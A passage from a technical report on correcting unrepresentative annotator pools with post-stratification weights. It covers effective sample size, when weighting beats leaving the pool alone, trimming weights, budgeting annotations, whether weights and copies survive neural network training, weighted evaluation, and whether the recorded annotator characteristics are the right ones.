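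Like weighting, estimating each group's labels separately requires data on annotators' characteristics, and jury learning also requires a record of which annotations came from the same person. Collecting this data creates a privacy risk, because a characteristic such as sexual orientation may be important for choosing a jury but harmful if it leaks. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators that others may be able to recover such details, and they leave open how to balance privacy and representation.

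## What weighting costs in precision and when to buy more annotations

Weighting corrects an unrepresentative pool by giving more weight to annotations from underrepresented groups, so the corrected figure is less precise than the number of annotations suggests. With few annotations, this loss of precision can add more error than the weights remove by reducing bias. The worked examples and thresholds below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

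### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted annotations that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish published the standard formula in 1965, and Sarig and colleagues give a proof. Suppose that n annotations have fixed weights wᵢ, and that their labels yᵢ are independent and all have variance σ². The weighted average is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. Multiplying a label by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant squared, and the variances of independent labels add up, so

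variance of the weighted average = σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

The plain average of m labels has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, m is simply n. Uneven weights make it smaller.

In the unbalanced PAIR data, each tweet had six A annotations with weight 1 and three B annotations with weight 2. The weights add up to 12 and their squares to 18, so the nine annotations have an effective sample size of 144/18, or 8. Copying the B annotations produces twelve rows but adds no new opinions, so a standard error that treats the rows as independent will be 18% too small. Collecting three new B annotations per tweet would have raised the effective sample size to 12.

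With post-stratification weights, the formula depends only on the population shares Pₛ and the number of annotations nₛ in each stratum:

m = 1 / Σ(Pₛ² / nₛ)

If a pool has 90 annotations from group A and 10 from group B, but the population is evenly split, the effective size after weighting is 1/(0.25/90 + 0.25/10), or 36. Weighting therefore loses almost two-thirds of the data's precision. The loss shrinks quickly as the pool becomes more balanced. With 75 annotations from A and 25 from B, the effective size is 75.

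Item-level weights reduce precision especially sharply. For the earlier post with 11 annotations from A and one from B, they give the 12 annotations an effective sample size of 3.7, compared with 9.8 under the pool-level weights.

Kish's formula is an approximation because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the labels. This assumption seldom holds exactly, since post-stratification is useful only when the groups label differently. If 30% of A and 80% of B would call a post offensive, the 100 annotations in the 90/10 pool are, after weighting, as precise as a balanced panel of about 40 people or a simple random sample of about 54. The random sample needs more people because its mix of A and B varies by chance.

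Weights reduce precision whether or not they remove any bias. Gelman describes 1988 pre-election polls that badly misrepresented the sizes of American households. This hardly affected the results, because household size had almost no relation to political preference. Sarig and colleagues advise leaving out characteristics unrelated to the answers, since weighting on them adds variance without reducing bias.

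### When weighting beats leaving the pool alone

Statisticians usually compare a biased estimate with a noisy one by their mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Let d be the gap between the rates at which A and B give a label. The 90/10 pool has 40 percentage points too many A annotations, so its unweighted average is off by 0.4d. If both rates are near one half, σ² is about 0.25, and the two errors are

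unweighted: 0.16d² + 0.25/n

weighted: 0.25/(0.36n) = 0.694/n

Weighting wins when the squared bias it removes, 0.16d², exceeds the variance it adds, 0.444/n. That happens when

n > 2.8/d²

The threshold is about 31 annotations for a gap of 30 points and 278 for a gap of 10 points. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points:

| Annotations | Unweighted, 10-point gap | Unweighted, 30-point gap | Weighted |
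|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 2.6 |

For any two groups with pool shares S_A and S_B, the condition is

n > σ² / (S_A × S_B × d²)

The threshold depends only on the pool and the gap, not on the population shares, because a target population further from the pool increases the squared bias and the added variance in the same proportion. For a 75/25 pool the threshold is 1.3/d², less than half the figure for the 90/10 pool.

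Weighting is better when the true gap between the groups is larger than the standard error of its estimate. Near that threshold, the data give little indication of whether weighting will help. Twelve annotations on one post are too few to tell, so the gap has to be estimated from many posts.

### A different threshold for a trained model

With 12 annotations from the 90/10 pool, weighting improves the label for a single post only if the groups differ by more than 48 points. Few posts divide people that sharply, so weighting would make most individual labels worse.

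But a model's prediction for a post draws on many similar posts. The noise in their labels largely averages out, while a gap between the groups in the same direction shifts all of them. If the model in effect averages over 50 similar posts with 12 annotations each, its prediction rests on 600 annotations, and weighting is better when the gap exceeds 7 points. Nobody can measure directly how many similar posts a neural network averages over, so the threshold for a model is somewhere between the thresholds for a single item and for the whole dataset. If B people take more offence than A people at some posts and less at others, only posts where the gap has the same direction can be counted together.

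Averaging over posts doesn't remove the quirks of individual annotators, because the same people label many posts. Suppose people's general readiness to take offence varies within each group with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the pool has 180 A people and 20 B people who all label equally often, the standard error of the measured gap can't fall below 3.5 points, however many posts they label. With 18 A people and two B people, it can't fall below 11 points. Weighting such a pool could do more harm than good even with 100,000 annotations, since half of the corrected result would depend on two people. A developer should therefore count the people in each group as well as the annotations.

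Ignoring repeated annotators can make a test seem to need far fewer annotations than it does. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) estimated how many annotations are needed to detect that one simulated model is worse than another. They resampled the toxicity dataset from the jury-learning study, in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments. When they treated annotations on different comments as unrelated, 500 were enough to find a difference in accuracy. When they kept the batches together, they needed 2,500. For measures based on the spread of ratings, the number rose from 500 to either 1,000 or 2,500, depending on the measure.

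### Trimming the largest weights

One compromise is to cap the largest weights, which is called trimming. Meta's *balance* software does this and then rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. It can also limit the loss of precision while fitting the weights. Capping reduces the variance but moves the scarce groups' shares back toward their shares of the pool, so some of the original bias returns.

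The next table shows the errors under different weight caps for the 90/10 pool, where B's full weight is 5 and the gap is 30 points. The caps apply before rescaling, and the errors are in percentage points.

| Cap | B's share of the weight | Effective size of 100 annotations | Remaining bias | Typical error, 100 annotations | Typical error, 1,000 annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36 | 0 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
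| 3 | 37.5% | 54 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 28.6% | 72 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| No weighting | 10% | 100 | 12 | 13.0 | 12.1 |

Capping weights at 3 gives a slightly better result than full weights with 100 annotations, but makes the typical error more than 50% larger with 1,000. The larger dataset reduces the variance but not the bias that the cap reintroduces. If a developer keeps the same cap as the dataset grows, it will eventually add more error than it removes.

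For two groups with equal variance, the best fraction of the full correction is

squared bias / (squared bias + added variance)

where both quantities compare the unweighted estimate with the fully weighted one. At the threshold they are equal, so half of the correction is better than either all or none of it. For 100 annotations and a 30-point gap, the best fraction is 76%, which gives B 41% of the weight.

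In Sarig and colleagues' simulated survey of 1,000 respondents, weighting reduced the effective sample size to 527 but cut the bias in the average happiness score from 7.7 points to 2.9. The squared bias fell by about 51, while the variance, judging by the published confidence intervals, rose by less than 0.2, so tighter trimming would have been a mistake there. The simulation was favourable to weighting because its designers made happiness depend on the characteristics they weighted by. In a real project, the developer doesn't know how much bias remains, and in 2023 Sarig and colleagues still listed choosing the cap on weights automatically, based on estimated mean squared error, as future work.

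### Which annotations to buy

New annotations from a scarce group reduce the variance without bringing back the bias. Starting from 90 A annotations and 10 B annotations, ten more from B raise the effective size from 36 to about 65, while ten more from A raise it to only about 36.4. Even an unlimited supply of A annotations couldn't raise it above 40, because the original ten B annotations would still carry half the weight. The ten new B annotations add 81 times as much effective size as ten new A annotations, so they are the better buy unless they cost more than 81 times as much.

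The best mix for a new dataset depends on the prices. If an annotation from stratum s costs cₛ and has variance σₛ², the developer wants to minimise Σ(Pₛ²σₛ² / nₛ) for a fixed total cost Σcₛnₛ. At the best mix, the last unit of money reduces the variance equally in every stratum. This gives

nₛ ∝ Pₛσₛ / √cₛ

With equal prices and equal variances, the formula gives the population shares, so a balanced panel is the best choice. Suppose instead that a B annotation costs four times as much as an A annotation, as it might if quotas for B are hard to fill. The square root of four is two, so an evenly split population calls for two A annotations for every B annotation. The table compares three ways to spend a budget that would buy 300 A annotations:

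| Mix | A annotations | B annotations | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 208 | 23 | 83 |
| Balanced panel | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Two to one | 100 | 50 | 133 |

The deliberately unbalanced dataset, with weights of 0.75 and 1.5, is worth 11% more than the balanced panel, so weighting is useful for more than repairing badly collected data. A developer who already has 90 annotations from A and 10 from B should buy only from B until there are 45 B annotations, and then buy two from A for each one from B.

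Mehrotra and colleagues directed their human annotations toward groups on which a language model performed badly, but the shift was modest. For people aged 50 and over, the average number of annotations rose from 9.2 to 12.2 in the politeness task and from 21.6 to 25.8 in the offensiveness task. Going from 9.2 to 12.2 independent annotations reduces random error by only about 13%. Because the total was fixed, other age groups received fewer annotations, which may partly explain why the average error across age groups increased.

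### Earlier work on group sizes in training data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in *Representation Matters*, but for groups in the data, such as older and younger patients with skin lesions, rather than groups of annotators. They trace the question of how many people to sample from each group back to at least a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. They prove that for almost any combination of weights and group sizes, there is another with the same expected loss but less variance, in which each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. If the loss varies equally within each group, the weights are equal and the group sizes match the target, as in the formula above for equal prices.

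One set of experiments varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. Weighting helped most when the group was almost absent, but less than a better mix of data did. It made little difference to models that predicted income and course completion, and it made a model of book ratings worse. The overall loss was fairly flat across the middle of that range, so having a reasonable amount of data from each group mattered more than matching an exact proportion. For skin lesions, the loss rose sharply only when the share of patients aged 55 and over fell below 20%.

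Rolf and colleagues also derive a reason to give small groups more than their population share of the data. In their model, a group's prediction error falls as its own data grow. If the error is inversely proportional to the amount of data and the groups are equally difficult, each group's best sample size is proportional to the square root of its population share. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then supply 25% of the data, whereas the formula for a combined label would give it 10%.

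The two results differ because the groups' random errors partly cancel in a combined label, but not when a model makes separate predictions for each group. Each group contributes Pₛ²/nₛ to the variance in the first case and Pₛ/nₛ in the second. A developer who trains one classifier on everyone's annotations should therefore sample groups in proportion to their population shares if annotations cost the same in every group. A developer who estimates each group's labels separately, and cares how accurate they are for each group, has a reason to oversample small groups.

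Choosing the mix from a pilot study is less reliable. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to predict which mix of history and fantasy reviews would minimise the loss for the worse-off genre. On average, the predicted mixes did better than equal shares or population shares. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

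More recently, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) questioned whether extra data from a group always help that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, they fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size with different mixes of groups. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source. They attribute the difference to how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representations. This finding doesn't carry over directly to annotators, because A and B people judge the same posts. If they disagree, more B annotations change the label that the model should learn, even if its representations don't distinguish the groups.

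### More items or more annotators per item

A developer who can collect 1,200 annotations could put 12 on each of 100 posts or one on each of 1,200. Kish's formula gives the same result for both designs because it doesn't account for differences between posts. Suppose that half of all annotations on a certain kind of post are "offensive", and that the true share varies between posts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average for that kind of post then has a standard error of 2.4 points with 100 posts and 1.4 points with 1,200. More posts are therefore better for learning a general pattern, provided that new posts cost little to obtain.

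Additional labels on one item also bring diminishing returns. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted one person's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue from other people's labels for the same line. On three datasets, a second label from someone else improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of labels, a search model ranked results better when it trained on more queries with fewer relevant passages each. Those labels were a language model's judgments of relevance, so the result is only an analogy for human disagreement.

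Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured what extra annotators contribute for a fixed set of items. The main dataset has 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 annotations of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on soft labels from random subsets of the annotators, and repeated the test on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Models trained on the full set of annotations did better than models trained on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved. "Match" is how closely the model predicts the distribution of answers, and "ranking" is how well its uncertainty identifies the items on which people disagree.

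| Annotations per item | Sentence pairs, match | Sentence pairs, ranking | Safety, match | Safety, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three annotations per item give most of the improvement in the match. *Distributions In, Distributions Out (2025)* likewise reports that soft labels still help with modest numbers of annotations. Going from three to ten annotations on each of Kohli's 2,179 training items takes about 15,000 more annotations, enough to put three on each of 5,000 new items. Kohli did not test adding new items instead, and calls the best split between more items and more annotations per item an open question.

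These figures also assume equally weighted annotations. A developer who weights a 90/10 pool to 50/50 would need about 28 annotations per item for an effective size of 10.

Test data need more annotators per item than training data. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models with budgets of 100 to 50,000 annotations. For every dataset, 1,000 annotations or fewer were enough to reliably detect the worse model on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 annotations per item. The best split between items and annotators per item depends on the measure (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*). More items help if the test checks only whether a model matches the majority, but capturing the range of opinion takes more annotators per item.

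Representing the population on every item is even harder. *Who and What? (2026)* points out that this requires many annotators per item and suggests that cost is the likely reason datasets lack this representation. If annotators are assigned at random from a pool that is 10% B, about 73% of posts with three annotations will have none from B, as will about 35% of those with ten.

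## Whether weights and copies change what a neural network learns

The calculations so far assume that a model trained on weighted annotations learns their weighted average, but a large neural network may not. Suppose an annotation with weight w labels a post offensive. It adds −w log p to the loss, where p is the predicted probability that the post is offensive. This term falls toward zero as p approaches 1, whether w is ⅔ or 2. If the network is large enough to fit every annotation this closely, the total loss approaches zero under any weights, so changing the weights no longer changes which solutions minimise the loss. Copying has the same problem, because a network that fits an annotation also fits its copies.

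### How the effect of weights fades

The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed about a test photograph, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The first figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which should raise it somewhat, but the comparison still suggests that the weights had little lasting effect.

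Byrd and Lipton took the idea from theory about linear models. When such a model can separate two classes perfectly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the parameters, and the boundary moves toward the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal explanation for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

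Weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10 each. Without weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183, whereas with weights it had improved on all four digits by step 70. In their mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution.

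The effect of weighting fades slowly, so many text classifiers may finish training before losing it. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weighting also kept some of its effect when they added a penalty on large parameters, a common way to limit overfitting. But the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty as well as the weights, and developers don't choose the penalty with population shares in mind.

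### Fine-tuned language models

In later experiments with BERT, weights and copies did harm when training continued too long. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments until the training loss was about 0.001. They balanced toxic and harmless comments by either sampling the rarer kind more often or giving it more weight. With both methods, accuracy on the group of comments that the model classified worst fell sharply during training. The researchers believe the model overfitted the few examples that were repeated most often or weighted most heavily. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the fall.

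Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, balanced the groups directly and saw the same decline. Discarding comments from the larger groups avoided the decline. Both studies grouped comments by label and by whether they mentioned an identity such as a religion, rather than by annotator.

Weights have more effect when a model has too few adjustable parameters to fit every label. A common example is retraining only the last layer of a network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights work in this case but must be larger than the class sizes imply. If the smaller of two classes makes up 20% of the examples, the class sizes imply a weight of 4. When the layer has one parameter for every five examples, their formula gives a weight of 7 to equalise the two classes' error rates.

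A developer shouldn't enlarge post-stratification weights in the same way, because their purpose is to match the population's average judgment, not to equalize error rates. Suppose stratum B makes up half the population but supplied only 20% of the annotations. A relative weight of 4 would give B the correct 50% of the total weight, while a relative weight of 7 would give it 64%.

Weights are still regularly used with large language models. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists reweighting among the most prominent tools for improving training data. Whether it helps can depend on the details of training. In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), weights calculated from raw gradients (the direction and size of the parameter change indicated by each example) made fine-tuning worse, but weights helped once the calculation accounted for how the training algorithm turns gradients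 into updates. Both works show that weights can affect large models, but they concern the usefulness of training examples and don't test whether weights correct for an unrepresentative annotator pool.

### When several people label the same text

In the classification experiments above, each image or text had one label, but annotation datasets often have several conflicting labels per text. The following argument is this report's own inference from the loss formula.

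In this example, a network can give each of two posts any probability. The first is the post about the politician's accent, which has 40 annotations, weighted ⅔ for A and 2 for B. The second has one annotation, from a B person who called it offensive.

| Post | "Offensive" annotations | Best prediction, unweighted | Best prediction, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 9 of 30 from A, 8 of 10 from B | 42.5% | 55% |
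| Second post | 1 of 1 from B | 100% | 100% |

A network gives one probability for each text, so it can't fit both the yes and the no annotations of the first post. Its average weighted loss on that post is lowest at a prediction of 55%, where it is 0.688, and longer training or a larger network can't reduce it further. For the second post, the best prediction is 100% at any weight, and raising the weight from 2 to 200 only changes how fast training approaches it.

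Similarly, the same context can have several continuations in a language model's training text. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) therefore writes the loss in terms of how often each continuation follows each context. The model's loss on that text can't fall below the entropy of those frequencies, which measures how varied the continuations are.

Part of the correction can still disappear when each post has only a few annotations. If all three annotators of a post are from A, their equal weights cancel, and a network that memorises the post's labels learns only A's view. Suppose every post divides people as the accent post does, and each post goes to random annotators from a pool that is 75% A. The table shows the average prediction on the training posts for a network that memorises each post's weighted share.

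| Annotations per post | Average prediction | Part of the correction that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 56% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 73% |
| 12 | 53.6% | 89% |

A network that learned the common pattern instead of memorising each post would predict about 55% in every row. Real networks partly memorise and partly learn common patterns, so a developer who relies on weights has a reason to collect at least a few annotations per item, even though annotating new items usually adds more information.

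Preference data often belong in the first row. In PRISM, for example, each prompt had one rater, so a scoring model with enough parameters and training could memorise every choice, and weights may then have little effect on what it learns. This can happen even when similar items have randomly conflicting labels. When Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of their training photographs, the weights still had little effect in the end, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

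A developer with such data relies on stopping training before the model memorises individual choices. In the sortition experiment, soft-panel training made only about two passes through the data, so fading is unlikely to explain its small gain.

### Weights, copies and random draws in small batches

Weights and copies give the same loss on the full dataset, but networks train on small random batches. If the pool is 90% A and 10% B and the population is evenly split, a batch of 32 weighted annotations contains about three from B on average, each with nine times the weight of an A annotation, and about 3% of batches contain none. With random resampling, half of each batch comes from B on average, and every annotation counts equally.

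An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out how much noisier weighting makes the updates. If all annotations have gradients of similar size and the average gradient is near zero, as it is close to the best fit, weighting multiplies the variance of the updates by

Σ Pₛ² / Sₛ

compared with resampling. For the 90/10 pool this is 2.8, which is also the number of annotations divided by their effective sample size, 100/36. Resampling avoids the extra noise within each batch but, like copying, adds no information.

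Noisy updates require a lower learning rate. In a simplified example with one annotation per update, An and colleagues' formulas imply that training on this pool becomes unstable near the correct solution at learning rates above 0.4 with weighting and above 2 with resampling.

They also compared the methods on bank records, using a small network that predicted which customers would open a savings account. About 11% had opened one, and the correction gave the two outcomes equal influence. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a random customer who opened an account above a random one who didn't. It averaged 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with weights and 0.928 with neither. But if they enlarged the smaller class to match the larger one, the resampled data had about 77% more rows. Five passes through it would then have included about 77% more updates, which may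 explain part of resampling's lead.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference in noise in a translation model trained on 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The gradient's size varied more between batches with weights (variance 2.25) than with resampling (0.62). The model also learned Romanian faster with resampling, although both methods reached the same loss on held-out data after enough training. When French replaced Czech, heavy resampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French.

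Li and colleagues therefore propose resampling heavily at first and returning to the original proportions later. This would be a poor choice for correcting an annotator pool, because ending training on the original proportions would pull predictions for disputed posts back toward the uncorrected figure.

Copying annotations keeps the updates about as smooth as resampling does, but it lengthens each pass through the data. In the PAIR simulation, copying raised the training data from 18,000 rows to 24,000, which with batches of 32 means 750 updates per pass instead of about 563. A developer who compares copied data with the original data should keep the number of updates equal.

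Heavy copying also makes memorisation easier. If the data contains 27 copies of each B annotation and two of each A annotation, five passes through the data expose the network to every B annotation 135 times and every A annotation 10 times. When each post has only one annotation, this repetition teaches the network a single person's judgement of that post.

Copying can also put the same annotation in both the training and test sets. If a developer copies each B annotation once and then assigns 80% of the rows to training at random, a B annotation in the test set has its duplicate in the training set 80% of the time, so a model can raise its test score by memorising. Eckman and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by tweet, which keeps all the annotations of a tweet in the same set. Weighted data with several annotations per text need the same precaution.

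### Weighting the evaluation

Weights on test data keep their effect, because the model never trains on those labels. This holds even if each test post has only one annotation.

Suppose that 40 test posts have one annotation each, 30 from A and 10 from B, and that 9 of the A annotations and 8 of the B annotations say "offensive". A classifier flags 8 of the 9 posts that A people found offensive and 4 of the 8 that B people did. Its sensitivity, the share of offensive posts that it catches, is 12/17, or 71%. With weights of ⅔ and 2, it is

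(8 × ⅔ + 4 × 2) / (9 × ⅔ + 8 × 2) = 61%

The unweighted figure is higher because the classifier works better for the group that supplied most of the test data.

In *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, Wadekar and Reiter (2024) checked such weighted scores by treating 116,761 respondents to American drug-use surveys as a complete population and repeatedly drawing samples of 10,000 with too many older people. They trained classifiers on part of each sample to predict illicit drug use and tested them on the rest. The weighted scores were closer than the unweighted ones to the classifiers' actual performance on the whole population. This was also true when they duplicated training examples to balance the outcomes, so a developer who copies annotations for training should still weight the test examples.

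Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, compared weighted training with weighted evaluation. They predicted diabetes from age and body mass index in an American health survey that deliberately included extra older people. The average age was 53.9 in the sample and 48.8 after weighting. They trained two models, one with the survey weights and one without, and calculated each model's AUROC in both ways:

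| Training | Ordinary AUROC | Weighted AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.782 | 0.809 (0.786–0.827) |
| Weighted | 0.782 | 0.830 (0.815–0.845) |

Weighted training made no difference to the ordinary score and raised the weighted score by 0.021, but the intervals overlap. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held out from training, the average weighted score was slightly lower with weighted training (0.763) than without it (0.768). Oh and colleagues mention no held-out data for the comparison in the table, and its higher scores suggest that they tested the models on the same data used to train them. The study is therefore weak evidence for weighted training.

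Changing the evaluation had a more consistent effect than changing the training. In cross-validation, weighting the evaluation raised AUROC by about 0.03 regardless of how Oh and colleagues had trained the model. They recommend weighting the evaluation if a researcher can make only one of the two changes.

These results don't apply directly to annotators. The model used decision trees rather than a neural network, and the weights applied to the people described in the data, whose diagnoses stay the same whatever their weights. Weighting annotators changes the correct answer, which makes weighted evaluation more important. For the accent post, the target moves from 42.5% to 55%, so an unweighted test would penalise a model for learning the population's view. AUROC is a poor measure here because it depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it would miss a shift that lowered every prediction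 by the same amount. A weighted loss or weighted calibration score would detect that shift.

Weighted held-out data can also help a developer decide when to stop training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that knowing the groups matters more for choosing between models than for training them. A developer could calculate the weighted loss on held-out posts after each pass and keep the version with the lowest loss. This guards against training for so long that the weights lose their effect or the network memorises the copied annotations. But weighting also makes the held-out loss less precise, and with few annotations it may be too noisy to distinguish one pass from the next.

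## Whether the groups and the target population are the right ones

A developer can calculate post-stratification weights correctly and still move the labels away from the population's view. Weighting only corrects the proportions of the recorded groups. It doesn't ensure that the annotators judge like other members of their groups, that these groups are the ones that matter, or that the chosen population is the right one.

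### When annotators are unlike the rest of their group

Take two groups of equal size, C and D. Annotators from both groups are somewhat readier to say yes than other members of their group:

| Group | Population share | Pool share | Yes, whole group | Yes, annotators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 66.7% | 40% | 45% |
| D | 50% | 33.3% | 60% | 70% |

The population would say yes 50% of the time. The unweighted pool says yes 53.3% of the time and the weighted pool 57.5%, so weighting raises the error from 3.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

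To see why, write aₛ for the rate among a group's annotators and rₛ for the rate in the whole group. The unweighted error then has two parts:

error = Σ (Sₛ − Pₛ)aₛ + Σ Pₛ(aₛ − rₛ)

The first part comes from the mix of groups. Group D is scarce in the pool, which lowers the result by 4.2 points. The second part comes from unusual annotators, who raise the result by 7.5 points. Weighting removes the first part, which had been offsetting more than half of the second.

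Weighting increases the error when the true figure is closer to the unweighted result than to the weighted one. Here it raises the result by 4.2 points, so it increases the error if annotators overstate their groups' yes rate by more than 2.1 points on average. If they understate it, weighting helps. For example, if the annotators' rates were 35% and 50%, the unweighted result would be 40% and the weighted one 42.5%, which is a little closer to the true figure of 50%.

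The annotations alone can't reveal the second part of the error, because they contain no labels from people who didn't annotate. One possible check is to ask the annotators a few questions whose answers are known for the population, such as whether they voted, and compare the weighted answers with official figures. A mismatch is a clear warning, but a match is only mildly reassuring, since annotators who vote at the typical rate can still be unusually hard to offend.

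Paying a small random sample of the population to label some of the same posts would be more informative. Suppose people's general readiness to say yes has a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. With 25 random people from each group, and enough posts per person to measure each one's readiness well, the average has a standard error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to detect an error of 7.5 points. But some of those invited will refuse, and they may be the people whose judgments the pool lacks. A developer can get a hint about how they would label by checking whether people who agreed only after reminders or higher pay label differently from those who agreed at once.

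Developers sometimes deliberately choose annotators who don't represent their groups. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI tended to reject applicants for the InstructGPT work who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This suited OpenAI's stated aim of aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. But if another developer screened annotators this way and then weighted them to match the public, each group would have the correct share of the weight but would still consist of people who judge like the researchers.

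### How much the recorded characteristics explain

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that weights can remove selection bias only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that cause it. Most projects that record any annotator characteristics record age, gender, race and education. When the task is labeling offensive language, annotators' attitudes may matter much more than these demographics.

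Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how annotators' characteristics related to how offensive they found those five. For gender and race, the paper reports standardised differences of 0.32 and 0.30, which the table gives as approximate correlations.

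| Characteristic | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman | 0.16 | 2.5% |
| Being Black rather than White | 0.10 | 1% |

These figures probably overstate how strongly attitudes are related to ratings. The researchers picked the posts by hand, averaging over five posts removes some of the noise in each person's ratings, and a question about racial resentment is close to the labelling task. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, found that ratings were linked to racist beliefs and views on hate speech in the same direction, but it found fewer clear associations overall.

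Even so, weighting by race and gender would do little to correct a pool with unusual attitudes. No census measures racist beliefs, so a developer would have to estimate how common they are from opinion surveys. Weighting by politics is more practical because polls and elections provide approximate population shares, and even carefully recruited pools may need it. Sap and colleagues screened applicants to get a politically diverse sample and still ended up with 59% liberals and 29% conservatives.

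The direction of the correction also depends on the post. Conservatives rated posts with swearwords as more offensive than liberals did, but rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Giving conservatives more weight would therefore raise the labels on posts with swearwords and lower them on anti-Black posts. A developer who looked only at the average over all posts might conclude that annotators' politics made no difference.

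Evidence on demographic characteristics is weaker than it first appears. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, which contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people whom a recruiting platform had matched to the US population on sex, age and race. For one task, 262 of them rated Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive). Black annotators' ratings were 0.29 points higher on average than White annotators', and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Ratings hardly differed between men and women or between people with different levels of education. In another task, rating the politeness of emails, graduates found the same emails slightly less polite than non-graduates did.

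Differences of this size limit what demographic weighting can achieve. If a group makes up 13% of the population and its ratings are 0.29 points higher than everyone else's, leaving the group out entirely lowers the average by less than 0.04 points on the five-point scale.

The differences may also be partly due to chance. Pei and Jurgens's statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others, so it treated 50 ratings by one strict person much like ratings by 50 people. When *Who and What?* allowed for each annotator's general strictness, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect of its own on the offensiveness ratings, or on the ratings in a second dataset about hate speech. This doesn't prove that the groups agree, because the method shrinks small and uncertain effects toward zero.

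Some combinations did affect ratings. The number of hateful words in a comment influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the hate-speech data, ratings fell with age among conservatives and rose with age among liberals. Raking on age and politics separately could miss this, because it may leave the wrong number of older conservatives.

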